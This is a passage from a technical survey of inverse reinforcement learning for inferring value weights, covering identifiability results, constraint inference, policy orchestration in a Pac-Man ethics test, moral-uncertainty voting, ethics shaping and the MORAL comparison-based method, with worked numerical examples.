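So far $\beta$ has been 1, and a higher value means fewer departures from the best option. With an efficiency weight of $w$, route 2 leads route 1 by $0.8 - 1.1w$. A driver who takes route 2 on 60% of trips therefore satisfies

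$$\beta\,(0.8 - 1.1w) = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, the efficiency weight and $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1, the efficiency weight is 0.36. If $\beta$ is 2, so that the driver's choices are twice as sharp, the weight is 0.54, and it approaches 8/11 as $\beta$ grows. Any efficiency weight from 0 to just below 8/11 fits the 60% for some $\beta$. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the driver strongly prefers route 2 but chooses carelessly, or slightly prefers it and chooses carefully.

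A different kind of choice can supply the second equation. Suppose the same driver takes the faster road, which gains 0.4 of efficiency and loses 0.5 of sustainability, on 55% of trips. This adds the equation $\beta\,(0.9w - 0.5) \approx 0.201$, and the only solution to both equations is a sharpness of about 3.4 and an efficiency weight of about 0.62. This assumes the driver is equally careful on both kinds of trip, which a tired or hurried person may not be.

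The result also depends on when the observer rescales the weights. An observer who wrongly assumes that $\beta$ is 1 and makes the weights sum to one during the search cannot match both frequencies. With equal numbers of the two trips, the best fit is an efficiency weight of about 0.53. If the observer still assumes that $\beta$ is 1 but lets the weights take any size, the search finds weights of 2.14 and 1.31, which match both frequencies. Rescaling these afterwards to sum to one gives the correct 0.62 and 0.38, because the error in $\beta$ changes the size of the weights but not their ratio.

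Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this result. For maximum-entropy models, a wrong noise level only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number, which doesn't change how it ranks policies. They also proved that any other mistake about the demonstrator's behaviour removes the guarantee that these models rank all policies correctly. For models that assume perfect choices, any mistake about the demonstrator's behaviour removes that guarantee.

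### Rules and habits mistaken for weights

Suppose the city centre closes to old diesel cars, and the driver owns one. They now take route 2 every time, even if they care almost only about speed. An observer who doesn't know about the ban sees someone who always picks the greener route. The maximum-entropy fit, with $\beta$ at 1 and weights that sum to one, sets the efficiency weight to 0, because that makes route 2 as probable as the model allows. An observer who knows about the ban learns nothing about the weights from these trips, since the driver had no other route to take.

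One remedy is to infer the rules together with the weights. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) does this for hard constraints, which it defines as states that nobody may enter. Its model gives zero probability to every trajectory through a forbidden state and divides the probability among the rest. Forbidding a state that no demonstrator visited can therefore raise the probability of the recorded trajectories but never lower it, so forbidding every unvisited state would give the best fit. To prevent this, the method adds one forbidden state at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stops when the improvement drops below a threshold.

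Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids with grass, rock, ordinary ground and impassable water. They mixed trajectories from two simulated travellers, one who likes grass and one who likes rock. This helps to separate rules from preferences, because travellers with opposite tastes are less likely to avoid the same tile out of dislike. Over 50 repetitions, the method found 95.5% of the forbidden tiles on average, and 87% of the tiles it marked as forbidden really were. In one example it correctly marked the water but also marked ordinary tiles that neither traveller had visited. If the threshold for marking a tile as forbidden is too low, the method marks tiles that travellers merely dislike, and if it is too high, it misses tiles that really are forbidden. Adding constraints to the model therefore replaces some errors in the weights with errors about what is forbidden.

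The method also gave water a negative weight for both travellers, which matches the simulation's settings. But once water is off limits, no permitted path crosses it, so its weight has no effect on behaviour and the demonstrations cannot confirm it.

Shah and colleagues note that their method doesn't cover rules that people sometimes break. A driver who usually keeps to the speed limit would still appear to place some weight on driving slowly. The method also doesn't cover habits, which don't forbid anything. An observer could look for a habit by waiting for the options to change. If roadworks on the highway removed the fuel saving on route 2, a driver who cared about fuel would have a reason to switch, while a driver who took route 2 out of habit would probably stay on it.

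### What a perfect record could establish

The theory of identifiability began with a harder problem, in which the observer has no value rewards and must find a number for every action in every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observer knows a noisy agent's policy exactly, as well as its noise level and the workings of the environment. They proved that the reward is still far from determined. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward fits the policy:

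$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ is the noise level, which corresponds to $1/\beta$, and $v(s)$ is how much the agent expects to gain from state $s$ onwards. The policy does not restrict $v$, so one number per state remains free. In a long-running task with as many states and actions as the Firefighters simulation, the observer would have to recover 8,400 reward numbers (1,200 states times 7 actions). The probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy provides only 7,200 independent constraints, which leaves 1,200 numbers free.

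An agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the later rewards it leads to, so raising the immediate reward and lowering later ones to compensate leaves every choice unchanged. Behaviour without noise narrows down the possible rewards even less, because a reward of 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for everything else always fits it.

Some of the differences between rewards that explain the same behaviour are harmless. Skalse and Abate proved that all the rewards that fit a noisy policy rank every policy in that environment in the same order. The rewards that fit a perfectly optimal agent all have the same best policies, but except in trivial tasks they can rank the others differently.

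A second environment can resolve the remaining ambiguity. If two agents share a reward but face different dynamics or have different discount factors, a change to the reward that leaves one agent's behaviour the same will usually alter the other's. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, which never affects behaviour. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed how to check whether two environments differ enough by calculating the rank of a matrix that stacks their transition probabilities. All 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions passed this check. However, they also found that when the state includes something that changes independently of the agent, such as the weather, no number of environments determines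 the whole reward.

### When only a few weights are unknown

Known value rewards make the problem much smaller. In the Firefighters simulation, they replace 8,400 unknown numbers with two. The formula from Cao and colleagues also shows when two sets of weights, $w$ and $w'$, produce the same noisy policy. Their rewards must differ by a function of the form

$$(w - w') \cdot R(s,a) = g(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,g(s').$$

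When this difference is summed along an agent's course of action, each term cancels the one before it, and on average only $g$ of the starting state remains. The combination $(w - w') \cdot V(\pi)$ is therefore the same for every policy $\pi$. If no combination of the value totals is the same for every policy, a noisy policy that is known exactly in a single environment determines the weights. If the noise level is unknown, the policy still determines their ratio.

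Most sets of values should pass this test, but some don't. For example, a donor might divide a fixed budget between two causes, with a separate value reward for the money given to each. The two amounts always add up to the budget, so increasing both weights equally doesn't affect the donor's choices. An observer can learn the difference between the weights from those choices, but not their ratio.

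The condition helps explain why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly but not those of the Roadworld agents. The firefighters' choices were noisy, while the Roadworld agents chose with perfect consistency, so it was impossible to tell from their choices where in each region their weights lay.

Rolland and colleagues tested whether a few unknown weights can be recovered, using a simulated firm that decides how much to invest. The firm's reward is a weighted sum of its sales, its remaining capital and its new investment, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. Because the firm's productivity drifts independently of its decisions, an observer who doesn't know these three components can't identify the reward. When the components were known, observing the firm under two levels of uncertainty about productivity was enough to recover the three weights exactly. The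 simulation had 400 states, and the observer knew the policies and the noise level, as the theory assumes.

Some of the field's most pessimistic results also apply less strongly when there are only a few weights to recover. Skalse and Abate showed that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to a badly wrong reward. These are worst cases over all possible rewards, most of which are not weighted sums of a few given values. Still, such errors can distort weights. Suppose someone can't decide whether to give up 1 unit of comfort now for 2 units of safety ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later safety counts as 1.20 units today, so this person weighs comfort 1.20 times as much as safety. With a discount factor of 0.9, it counts as 0.70 units, so comfort weighs only 0.70 times as much. This modest change in the assumed discount factor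 reverses which value seems more important. Skalse and Abate add that standard models assume people discount at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests they don't.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues say ambiguity is not a problem when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. By this standard, the wrong weights in Roadworld are good enough for a navigation system on the same roads, but not for describing what the agent cares about.

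The recovered weights can also fail on new roads. Suppose a new expressway saves 1 unit of time but burns 4 extra units of fuel, with no difference in comfort. The agent with true weights of (0, 0.33, 0.67) gains 0.67 and takes it. With the recovered weights of (0.148, 0.405, 0.447), the expressway scores 0.447 − 4 × 0.148, or about −0.15, so a system that used them would avoid it. The error made no difference on the old roads, where time and fuel mostly rose and fell together, but the expressway reduces time while increasing fuel use. The 95% preference accuracy hints at this problem, since it means the recovered weights misjudge about one in twenty random pairs of trajectories even on the old network.

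Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward learned in two environments can be used safely in a third if and only if observing an agent in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They illustrated this with a 400-state grid in which wind pushes the agent around. The agent can't affect the wind, so the reward is never fully identifiable. However, after observing agents under four different wind patterns, they could train an optimal agent for any other pattern, because the remaining ambiguity in the reward did not affect which actions were best.

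### Ways to narrow down the weights

In theory, varied environments make weights over values easier to recover if the trade-offs between those values differ. In Roadworld, a single fast road with high fuel consumption could help, whereas ten more neighbourhoods where fast roads also save fuel would hardly do so. An observer who can't move people to other cities can instead follow one person as the environment changes over time, as Rolland and colleagues suggest. Cao and colleagues warn that the environments must differ enough, because if they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

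Inferring a person's weights from varied environments also assumes that the weights stay the same across them, which may be untrue. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that drivers might generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. An observer who pooled both kinds of trips would get average weights that don't describe the driver in either setting.

Comparisons between suboptimal trajectories cover choices that demonstrations never include. Two poor routes may differ greatly in fuel but hardly at all in time, and since a competent driver takes neither, we can only learn which one they think is worse by asking. In Roadworld, the weights recovered for the first agent gave the wrong preference for roughly 50 pairs in 1,000, and the agent's answer to any one of those pairs would have ruled the weights out. Methods that select which questions to ask are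 designed to find such pairs. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each source resolves something that the other doesn't. They also found that most sources leave similar ambiguities within the same environment, and they recommend adding data from other environments.

An observer can also report all the weights that remain possible. Skalse and colleagues do this for rewards in general, instead of adding assumptions until only one answer is left. For the driver who always takes route 2, the observer would report an efficiency weight between 0 and 0.73. If all weights were equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely within that range, and there is a 24% chance that the weight exceeds 5/9 and the driver would want the faster road. The 24% depends on the starting assumption, and more trips on route 2 would not correct it. The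 range is still useful to software that acts for the driver, which could choose route 2 on its own and ask before taking the faster road.

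## Policy orchestration of an ethical policy and a task policy

A designer can often write down a reward for the task that software does for people, but the values the software should respect may exist only in examples of good behaviour. Policy orchestration, the method of Noothigattu and colleagues, trains one policy for the task and another for the values, and an orchestrator learns which of the two should act at each step. They introduced it in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* and later published a shorter account with the same results, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019).

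### Two policies and an orchestrator

The agent faces a reward vector with one entry missing. After every action it observes the task reward, but for the norm it has only the recorded trajectories of demonstrators who keep to it. Noothigattu and colleagues proceed in four stages:

1. They apply IRL to the demonstrations, fitting weights to known features as Abbeel and Ng did. The result is a constraint reward.
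2. They train a policy to maximize the constraint reward. This is the ethical policy, which they themselves call constraint-obeying.
3. They train a task policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward alone.
4. They train the orchestrator to choose between the two finished policies, based on a few features of the current state.

The 2019 account gives several reasons against letting the ethical policy choose every action. People who demonstrate a norm well may be poor at the task. The combined agent may find ways to mix the policies that no demonstrator thought of, and so score higher than any of them without breaking the norm. Some situations are also too dangerous or expensive to demonstrate, and there the agent can fall back on what it learned from the task. The weakness of this last argument is that nobody has shown the agent what the norm requires in those situations either,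 so relying on the task policy is safe only if the norm is not at stake.

### How the orchestrator learns

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide plays between trying them out and using the one that has paid best so far. In the contextual version, the gambler sees some information before each play, and the best machine may depend on it. Here, the two policies are the machines.

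Suppose that the orchestrator picks policy $k$ at step $t$, and that the policy's action leads to state $s_{t+1}$. The orchestrator then receives the payoff

$$r_k(t) = \lambda\left[r^C(t) + \gamma V^C(s_{t+1})\right] + (1-\lambda)\left[r^R(t) + \gamma V^R(s_{t+1})\right].$$

The constraint reward and the task reward for the action are $r^C(t)$ and $r^R(t)$. An action can also affect later rewards, so each bracket includes the discounted value of the next state. $V^C$ is the constraint reward the agent can expect if the ethical policy acts from then on, and $V^R$ is the task reward it can expect if the task policy does. The user chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 0 only the task counts, so the orchestrator should always pick the task policy, and at 1 it should always pick the ethical policy.

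To illustrate the payoff with invented numbers, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The agent stands next to an item that the task rewards it for taking but the norm forbids it to take. The ethical policy would step away, and the task policy would take the item.

| | Ethical policy: step away | Task policy: take it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint reward now | 0 | −9 |
| Task reward now | 0 | 1 |
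| Constraint value of next state | 10 | 10 |
| Task value of next state | 10 | 10 |
| Payoff | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 9 = 9 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The ethical policy has the higher weighted reward here. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.05 raises the task policy's weighted reward to 9.5 and leaves the ethical policy's at 9, so the order reverses. The two are equal at $\lambda = 0.1$, where, after weighting, the task policy's gain of 1 on the task offsets its loss of 9 on the constraint.

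The orchestrator starts without these payoffs and learns them by Thompson sampling, observing only the payoff of the policy it picks. For each policy, it keeps an estimate of how the payoff depends on the context and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. At each step, it randomly draws a plausible version of each estimate, picks the policy with the higher payoff under those draws, and updates that policy's estimate with the observed payoff. The draws for a rarely tried policy vary widely, so that policy sometimes looks better and is tried again. As evidence accumulates, the draws vary less, and the orchestrator settles on the policy with the higher payoff in each context.

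The estimate is a linear regression. If $c$ is the list of context features, the orchestrator updates

$$B_k \leftarrow B_k + cc^\top, \qquad f_k \leftarrow f_k + r_k c, \qquad \hat\mu_k = B_k^{-1} f_k,$$

starting with $B_k$ as the identity matrix and $f_k$ as zero. It predicts a payoff of $\hat\mu_k \cdot c$ and draws its samples from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu_k$ and covariance $v^2 B_k^{-1}$, where $v$ controls how much it experiments. Take a context of two features, a constant 1 and the distance to the forbidden object, which is also 1. If the orchestrator first picks the ethical policy and receives 9, then

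$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f = \begin{pmatrix} 9 \\ 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the same context, the predicted payoff for the ethical policy is now 3 + 3 = 6. This is below the observed 9 because the regression starts from zero and one observation moves it only part of the way. The variance of the sampled prediction falls from $2v^2$ to two thirds of $v^2$. The task policy still has a prediction of 0 and the original variance. If $v$ is 5, the ethical policy has the higher sampled prediction in the next draw about 77% of the time. Otherwise, the task policy gets its first trial. A payoff of 6 would then raise the task policy's prediction to 4, still below the ethical policy's 6.

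### The Pac-Man test

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on the video game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze and earns 10 points for each of 97 dots and 500 for clearing them all. The player loses 1 point with every step, and colliding with a ghost deducts 500 points and ends the game. Eating one of two special capsules makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, during which they move at half speed and the player can eat them for 200 points each. The norm, which the agent has to learn from examples, is not to eat ghosts.

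The researchers would have preferred human demonstrations but used computer-generated ones. They trained a player on the ordinary rewards with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, and replaced 3% of its actions with random ones to imitate human error. They learned the constraint reward from 100 such demonstrations. The table shows how each of the two policies performed on its own over 100 games.

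| | Average score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | 1,675.86 | 2,170 |
| Ethical policy | 1,268.52 | 1,370 without eating ghosts |

The ethical policy ate 0.03 ghosts per game, or about three in the whole test.

They then trained an orchestrator for 100 games at each of many settings of $\lambda$ and tested each one on another 100 games. With $\lambda$ at 0.215 or lower, the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. The constraint reward may explain this abrupt change. After the researchers rescaled that reward to a size similar to the task reward, it included a penalty of roughly 930 for each ghost. If we ignore the values of later states, eating a ghost is worth $200(1-\lambda) - 930\lambda$, which is zero at a $\lambda$ of about 0.18, not far below the observed threshold. The calculation is nearly the same for every edible ghost, so when one stops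 being worth eating, almost all of them do. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.9 would barely change the number of ghosts eaten.

At moderate settings above the tipping point, the orchestrator learned to use the task policy until the agent ate a capsule, switch to the ethical policy while any ghost was scared, and switch back when the effect wore off. This makes sense because the agent can break the norm only while there are scared ghosts. But the researchers had made this pattern easy to find by choosing the relevant feature themselves. Apart from the constant, the context contained only the distance to the nearest scared ghost. For a norm such as fairness, researchers may not know which features indicate that a violation is possible.

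Orchestration could also add only about 100 points without violating the norm, because an agent that eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370 and the ethical policy already averaged 1,268.52.

### The weight check

Before learning the constraint reward, Noothigattu and colleagues checked their IRL algorithm on 100 trajectories from the task policy, whose true reward they knew. The first two rows of the table show the result. The other two compare the reward of the demonstrator that avoids ghosts with the constraint reward learned from it, assuming that the penalty of 1,000 was added to the usual bonus of 200. The recovered weights are in thousandths, so only the proportions within a row are comparable.

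| | Dot | Win | Ghost eaten | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True task reward | 10 | 500 | 200 | −500 |
| Recovered task reward | 2.44 | 138.80 | 282.49 | −949.17 |
| Demonstrator's true reward | 10 | 500 | −800 | −500 |
| Recovered constraint reward | 2.84 | 55.07 | −970.59 | −234.34 |

In the true task reward, a ghost is worth 0.4 of a win. In the recovered reward, a ghost is worth about twice as much as a win, and the penalty for a loss is nearly seven times the reward for a win. The researchers still describe the two rewards as producing almost equivalent policies, but they give no figure for the difference.

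Their description is more plausible than the proportions suggest. Every finished game is either a win or a loss, so apart from discounting, adding the same amount to both weights doesn't change behaviour, and only the gap between them matters. That gap is 1,000 in the true reward and 1,088 in the recovered one, so a ghost is worth 20% of the gap in the first and 26% in the second. Near the end of a game, the agent should therefore chase a ghost if the chance of turning a win into a loss is below 20% under the true reward, or below 26% under the recovered one. At the start of the game, when a loss also forfeits the dots, the limits are about 10% and 21%. The recovered reward therefore makes the agent somewhat more reckless, but by much less than the fivefold error in the ratio of ghosts to wins would suggest.

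The same correction does not fix the constraint reward. In the demonstrator's reward, the penalty for a ghost is 0.8 times the gap between a win and a loss, but in the recovered reward it is 3.4 times the gap. This is probably because a player who already avoids ghosts would hardly behave differently if the penalty were larger.

The recovered reward is still good enough to imitate the demonstrator, but the size of the penalty matters once the orchestrator weighs it against points. If the constraint reward had the demonstrator's own proportions and the same overall size, the penalty would be about 535, and the rough calculation would put the tipping point, where the agent starts to obey the norm, at 0.27 instead of 0.18. The tipping point thus depends partly on the size of the penalty, which the demonstrations barely determine.

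### What the user still has to set

In orchestration, IRL learns only the feature weights inside the constraint reward, which in Pac-Man apply to dots, wins, ghosts and losses. The user sets $\lambda$, the balance between the constraint reward and the task reward, by hand. Noothigattu and colleagues leave open whether an agent could learn $\lambda$ from demonstrations. Peschl and colleagues point to the hand-set $\lambda$ as a difference from their own method, which infers the trade-off from a person's answers to comparison questions.

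The weight $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the rewards it multiplies, and the researchers had to choose the scale of the constraint reward. They set it so that the absolute values of its weights add up to about the same total as in the task reward, which is a reasonable convention but has no ethical meaning. If the constraint reward were twice as large, the rough tipping point would fall from 0.18 to 0.10, even with the same norm and demonstrations.

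Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, show the same sensitivity in agents that divide their confidence between moral theories. In their version of the trolley problem, an agent can steer a vehicle away from several people and into one person. The utilitarian theory counts the people harmed, and the deontological theory scores the act of switching as −1. If the agent weights the theories equally and adds their scores, it switches when it can spare more than 2 people. If switching scores −10 instead, the agent switches only when it can spare more than 11. Both scores express the same deontological preference, because the theory only ranks not switching above switching, and its units have no established relation to a count of people.

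Their remedy, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary between the available actions. The two versions of deontology then lead to the same decisions. An orchestrator could rescale its two rewards the same way so that $\lambda$ keeps its meaning when the units change, but the user would still have to choose its value.

### Combining policies, rewards or data

Noothigattu and colleagues describe two other stages at which a designer could combine ethics and task. The designer could add the constraint reward to the task reward and train a single policy on the sum, or mix trajectories from the task policy with the ethical demonstrations and apply IRL to the mixture. Each option needs a number like $\lambda$, which for combined data could be the share of trajectories from each source. The researchers chose to combine policies because it shows which policy is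 acting, but they did not test the three options against each other.

Combining the data seems the weakest choice. IRL fits a single reward to all the trajectories, but they come from two players with opposite attitudes to ghosts. The learned reward is likely to be a compromise that describes neither player, and the designer can no longer tell which part of it came from the norm.

The case for combining rewards is stronger. Peschl and colleagues point out that it lets an agent learn Pareto-optimal policies, though with less interpretability, whereas an orchestrator can only choose between what two existing policies would do. Ecoffet and Lehman's discussion of voting between moral theories includes an example of what this restriction can lose. One theory scores three actions 0, 99 and 100, and the other scores them 100, 99 and 0. The middle action scores almost the maximum under both theories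 but is not the highest-scoring action under either. An orchestrator with one policy for each theory would never take it, but a policy trained on the equally weighted sum would, because the middle action scores 99 and the others score 50.

*Ethics shaping* is an early method that adjusts the agent's rewards. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) use records of people pursuing many different goals to estimate how likely a person is to take each action in each state. They assume that most people behave ethically most of the time. The agent receives a penalty for taking an action that it favours but people almost never take, and a bonus for taking one that it neglects but people nearly always take. Both grow with the distance between the agent's policy and the human one.

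In one test, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk. There are 16 babies on the floor, 5 of them crying. Walking through a crying baby's square comforts it, but walking through any other baby's square hurts it. The task reward doesn't depend on the babies, and there are 48,620 equally short routes to the milk. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. It comforted more crying babies than the simulated people in the data did, who wandered at random and helped only when they were next to a crying baby. An agent trained on the combined reward can plan ahead for both goals, which neither policy in an orchestrated pair has learned to do.

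A recent variant multiplies rewards instead of adding them. In *HAVA* by Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), the agent has a reputation between 0 and 1 that drops when it violates a norm and recovers slowly while it behaves well. The agent receives only that fraction of any positive task reward, and a low reputation makes negative rewards up to twice as bad. The user sets the speed of recovery. In a small grid where a social norm forbids walking on the lawn, the best policy cut straight across the lawn when reputation recovered within 4 steps, and went around it when recovery took 9 steps or more. The user doesn't have to set a penalty for each violation, but the chosen recovery speed still determines how much a violation reduces later rewards. *HAVA* handles safety and legal rules separately, by blocking any action that would break them.

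Separate policies make it easier to try different trade-offs when the user is unsure which to choose. Noothigattu and colleagues only had to retrain the orchestrator for each new $\lambda$, while a designer who combines the rewards normally has to train a new policy.

### Values that assume one policy stays in control

The payoff formula contains an inconsistency. $V^C$ is correct if the ethical policy chooses every later action, and $V^R$ is correct if the task policy does. Both cannot happen, and under an orchestrator that switches, neither does. If each policy is the best one for its own reward, then in any state

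$$\lambda V^C(s) + (1-\lambda) V^R(s) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \left[\lambda V^C_\pi(s) + (1-\lambda) V^R_\pi(s)\right],$$

where $V^C_\pi$ and $V^R_\pi$ are the values of following a single policy $\pi$ from then on. The left side adds the best possible future for the norm to the best possible future for the task. The right side is the most that any one course of action can achieve. The more the two policies disagree about what to do next, the larger the gap can be.

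Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same error in agents that add up the advice of several specialized learners. Suppose there are two goals worth 1 each, reaching either one ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going for a goal is worth 1. Waiting one step appears to be worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each learner assumes the agent will go for that learner's goal next. The agent therefore waits, and at the next step it faces the same calculation. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor, and they found attractors in a game similar to Pac-Man, with a separate learner for each piece of fruit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player walked to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close.

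An orchestrator is less likely to get stuck this way, since it can stand still only if one of its two policies would. But it can start a plan and not finish it. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate this with another trolley problem, in which the agent can save the people on the track by pushing a large man, but only after lying to the guard who protects him. When each theory's values were calculated as if that theory would control the next step, agents often lied to the guard and then did not push the man, so they had lied without saving anyone.

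In an invented example, saving the people is worth 10 under the utilitarian theory, lying is worth −1 and pushing −20 under the deontological theory, and the theories have equal weight. At the first step, the utilitarian value of lying is 10, which assumes that the agent will push at the second step. Lying therefore scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, against 0 for doing nothing, so the agent lies. At the second step, pushing scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, so the agent doesn't push. If the utilitarian value of lying had taken this into account, it would have been 0, and lying would have scored −0.5.

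The orchestrated Pac-Man agent may do something similar on a small scale. At moderate settings, it follows the task policy until it eats a capsule. Capsules are worth seeking under the task policy because they make ghosts edible, but once the agent eats one, the ethical policy takes over and the agent never gets the bonus for eating ghosts. This matters little in Pac-Man, since a detour loses only a few points and scared ghosts are at least harmless. The flaw would be more serious if the first step were itself harmful, as with the lie.

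The known remedy is to value each reward under the behaviour the agent will actually follow. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), Russell and Zimdars showed that an agent built from several learners behaves suboptimally if each learner assumes it will make the next choice. If each instead learns from the choices the combined agent actually makes, the agent reaches an optimal policy. Laroche and colleagues proved a similar result for learners that see the whole state, but not for those that see only part of it. When Ecoffet and Lehman made this change, the agent almost never told the pointless lie, and they attributed the rare exceptions to unstable training. In policy orchestration, the remedy would mean re-estimating $V^C$ and $V^R$ whenever the orchestrator's policy changes. Both would then depend on $\lambda$, so adjusting $\lambda$ would take more work.

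### Whether the learned policy is ethical

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik raise a philosophical objection that applies to calling one of the two policies "ethical". Metanormative theory is the study of what makes a standard of any kind, moral or otherwise, apply to an action. They argue that words such as "right" and "good" must be tied to a particular standard. In reinforcement learning, the natural candidate is a reward function, so an agent whose behaviour we want to call moral needs a reward function for morality separate from the one for its own goals.

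The Pac-Man agent has no such function. Its constraint reward penalizes eating ghosts, but it also rewards eating dots and winning, so a policy that maximizes it is best for a mixture of morality and the game, not for either alone. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for applying moral terms to this policy. They acknowledge that the researchers never call it the moral policy outright, although the researchers seem to imply it.

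In practice, $\lambda$ doesn't weigh ethics against the task, because the constraint reward also includes winning. Even at $\lambda = 1$, the agent is still trying to win. A designer could remove the overlap by keeping only the ghost penalty, which would leave a reward for the norm alone. But the designer would have to know that ghosts are morally relevant and dots are not, and the demonstrations contain no such labels. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this problem by learning a separate reward for each value from people's judgments of trajectories on one named value at a time.

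Unlike a single policy trained on a combined reward, orchestration provides a visible record of which policy acted at each step. If the agent eats a ghost while the task policy is in control, the orchestrator should have switched, and the designer can check its context features or $\lambda$. If the ethical policy is in control, the fault is more likely to lie in the demonstrations or in the reward IRL inferred from them. The basis for each choice is also easy to inspect, since in Pac-Man the orchestrator's estimate for each policy consists of two numbers.

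However, Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the policies themselves may be hard to interpret, so the record may not explain why the policy in control chose a particular action. It also falls short of the explanations that Knoks and Slavkovik would like moral agents to give. Someone who breaks a promise to save a drowning child can cite the child's danger as the reason, and can still recognize the promise as a reason against doing so. A record that the ethical policy was in control contains neither reason.

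### Switching between ethical theories

A later paper, *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025), proposes orchestration between two ethical policies. A guard first rules out any action that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A router then uses the context to choose between a virtue policy, which aims at a consistent character, and a utilitarian policy, which aims at good outcomes. If neither is suitable, the agent falls back on a safe option. The router would learn when to switch by interacting with other agents, with long-term cooperation as the goal.

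The guard removes one weakness of the Pac-Man design, in which a low enough $\lambda$ lets the agent accept any violation in exchange for points. The continuation problem could return if the router hands over to the virtue policy after the utilitarian policy has begun a plan whose early steps make sense only if it stays in control. Ghasemi and Crowley describe virtues as habits that persist when incentives and partners change, but a virtue policy affects behaviour only when the router selects it, so the router would also need to remain stable under those changes. They present the design as a conceptual framework without experiments and leave open whether a system can switch between the two policies effectively.

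## Asking for comparisons to settle the weights

In policy orchestration, the user has to find a good $\lambda$ by trying several values and watching what the agent does. Many people would find it easier to watch two trajectories and say which is better. MORAL (multi-objective reinforced active learning) infers weights from such comparisons. Peschl and colleagues designed it for cases where several experts demonstrate different norms and a separate person, the judge, decides how to balance them. The judge's answers, rather than the experts' behaviour, determine the weight on each expert.

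### One reward for each expert

MORAL first turns each expert's demonstrations into a reward function by adversarial IRL. This is a form of maximum-entropy IRL for tasks that are too large for a state-by-state calculation. It trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy $\pi$ that learns to act like the expert, and the other is a discriminator that learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. For a step that leads from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, the discriminator estimates the probability that it came from expert $i$ as

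$$D_i = \frac{\exp f_i(s,a,s')}{\exp f_i(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The policy's reward for the step is $\log D_i - \log(1 - D_i)$, which simplifies to $f_i - \log \pi$. The $f_i$ term is high for steps typical of the expert, and the $-\log \pi$ term rewards varied behaviour. If training succeeds, the policy imitates the expert, and $f_i$ is a reward that explains the expert's behaviour.

The learned rewards can differ greatly in scale. Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, the master's thesis behind MORAL, found that even a slight change in the demonstrations could produce a reward of a very different size. MORAL therefore divides each reward by the size of the average total that the imitating policy earns:

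$$f_i \leftarrow \frac{f_i}{|J(\pi_i)|}.$$

Here $J(\pi_i)$ is that average total. A policy that perfectly imitates any expert then scores about 1 in absolute value under that expert's own reward, so the weights have a common unit.

The unit is still partly arbitrary. In a task with a fixed number of steps, adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't affect behaviour, but it changes $J(\pi_i)$. Two rewards that fit an expert equally well can therefore have different scales after the division, and the judge's weights would have to differ to compensate.

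### The training loop

With the rewards in place, MORAL learns the weights and trains the agent at the same time:

1. Collect the experts' rewards, and the task reward if there is one, in a reward vector $r$.
2. Start with a distribution over weights. All lists of non-negative weights whose squares sum to at most 1 are equally likely.
3. Train the agent for a fixed number of steps on the average weighted reward, $\mathbb{E}[w] \cdot r$.
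4. During this training, draw pairs of trajectories from the agent's own experience and keep the pair that would make the most useful question.
5. Show that pair to the judge, update the distribution with the answer, and return to step 3.

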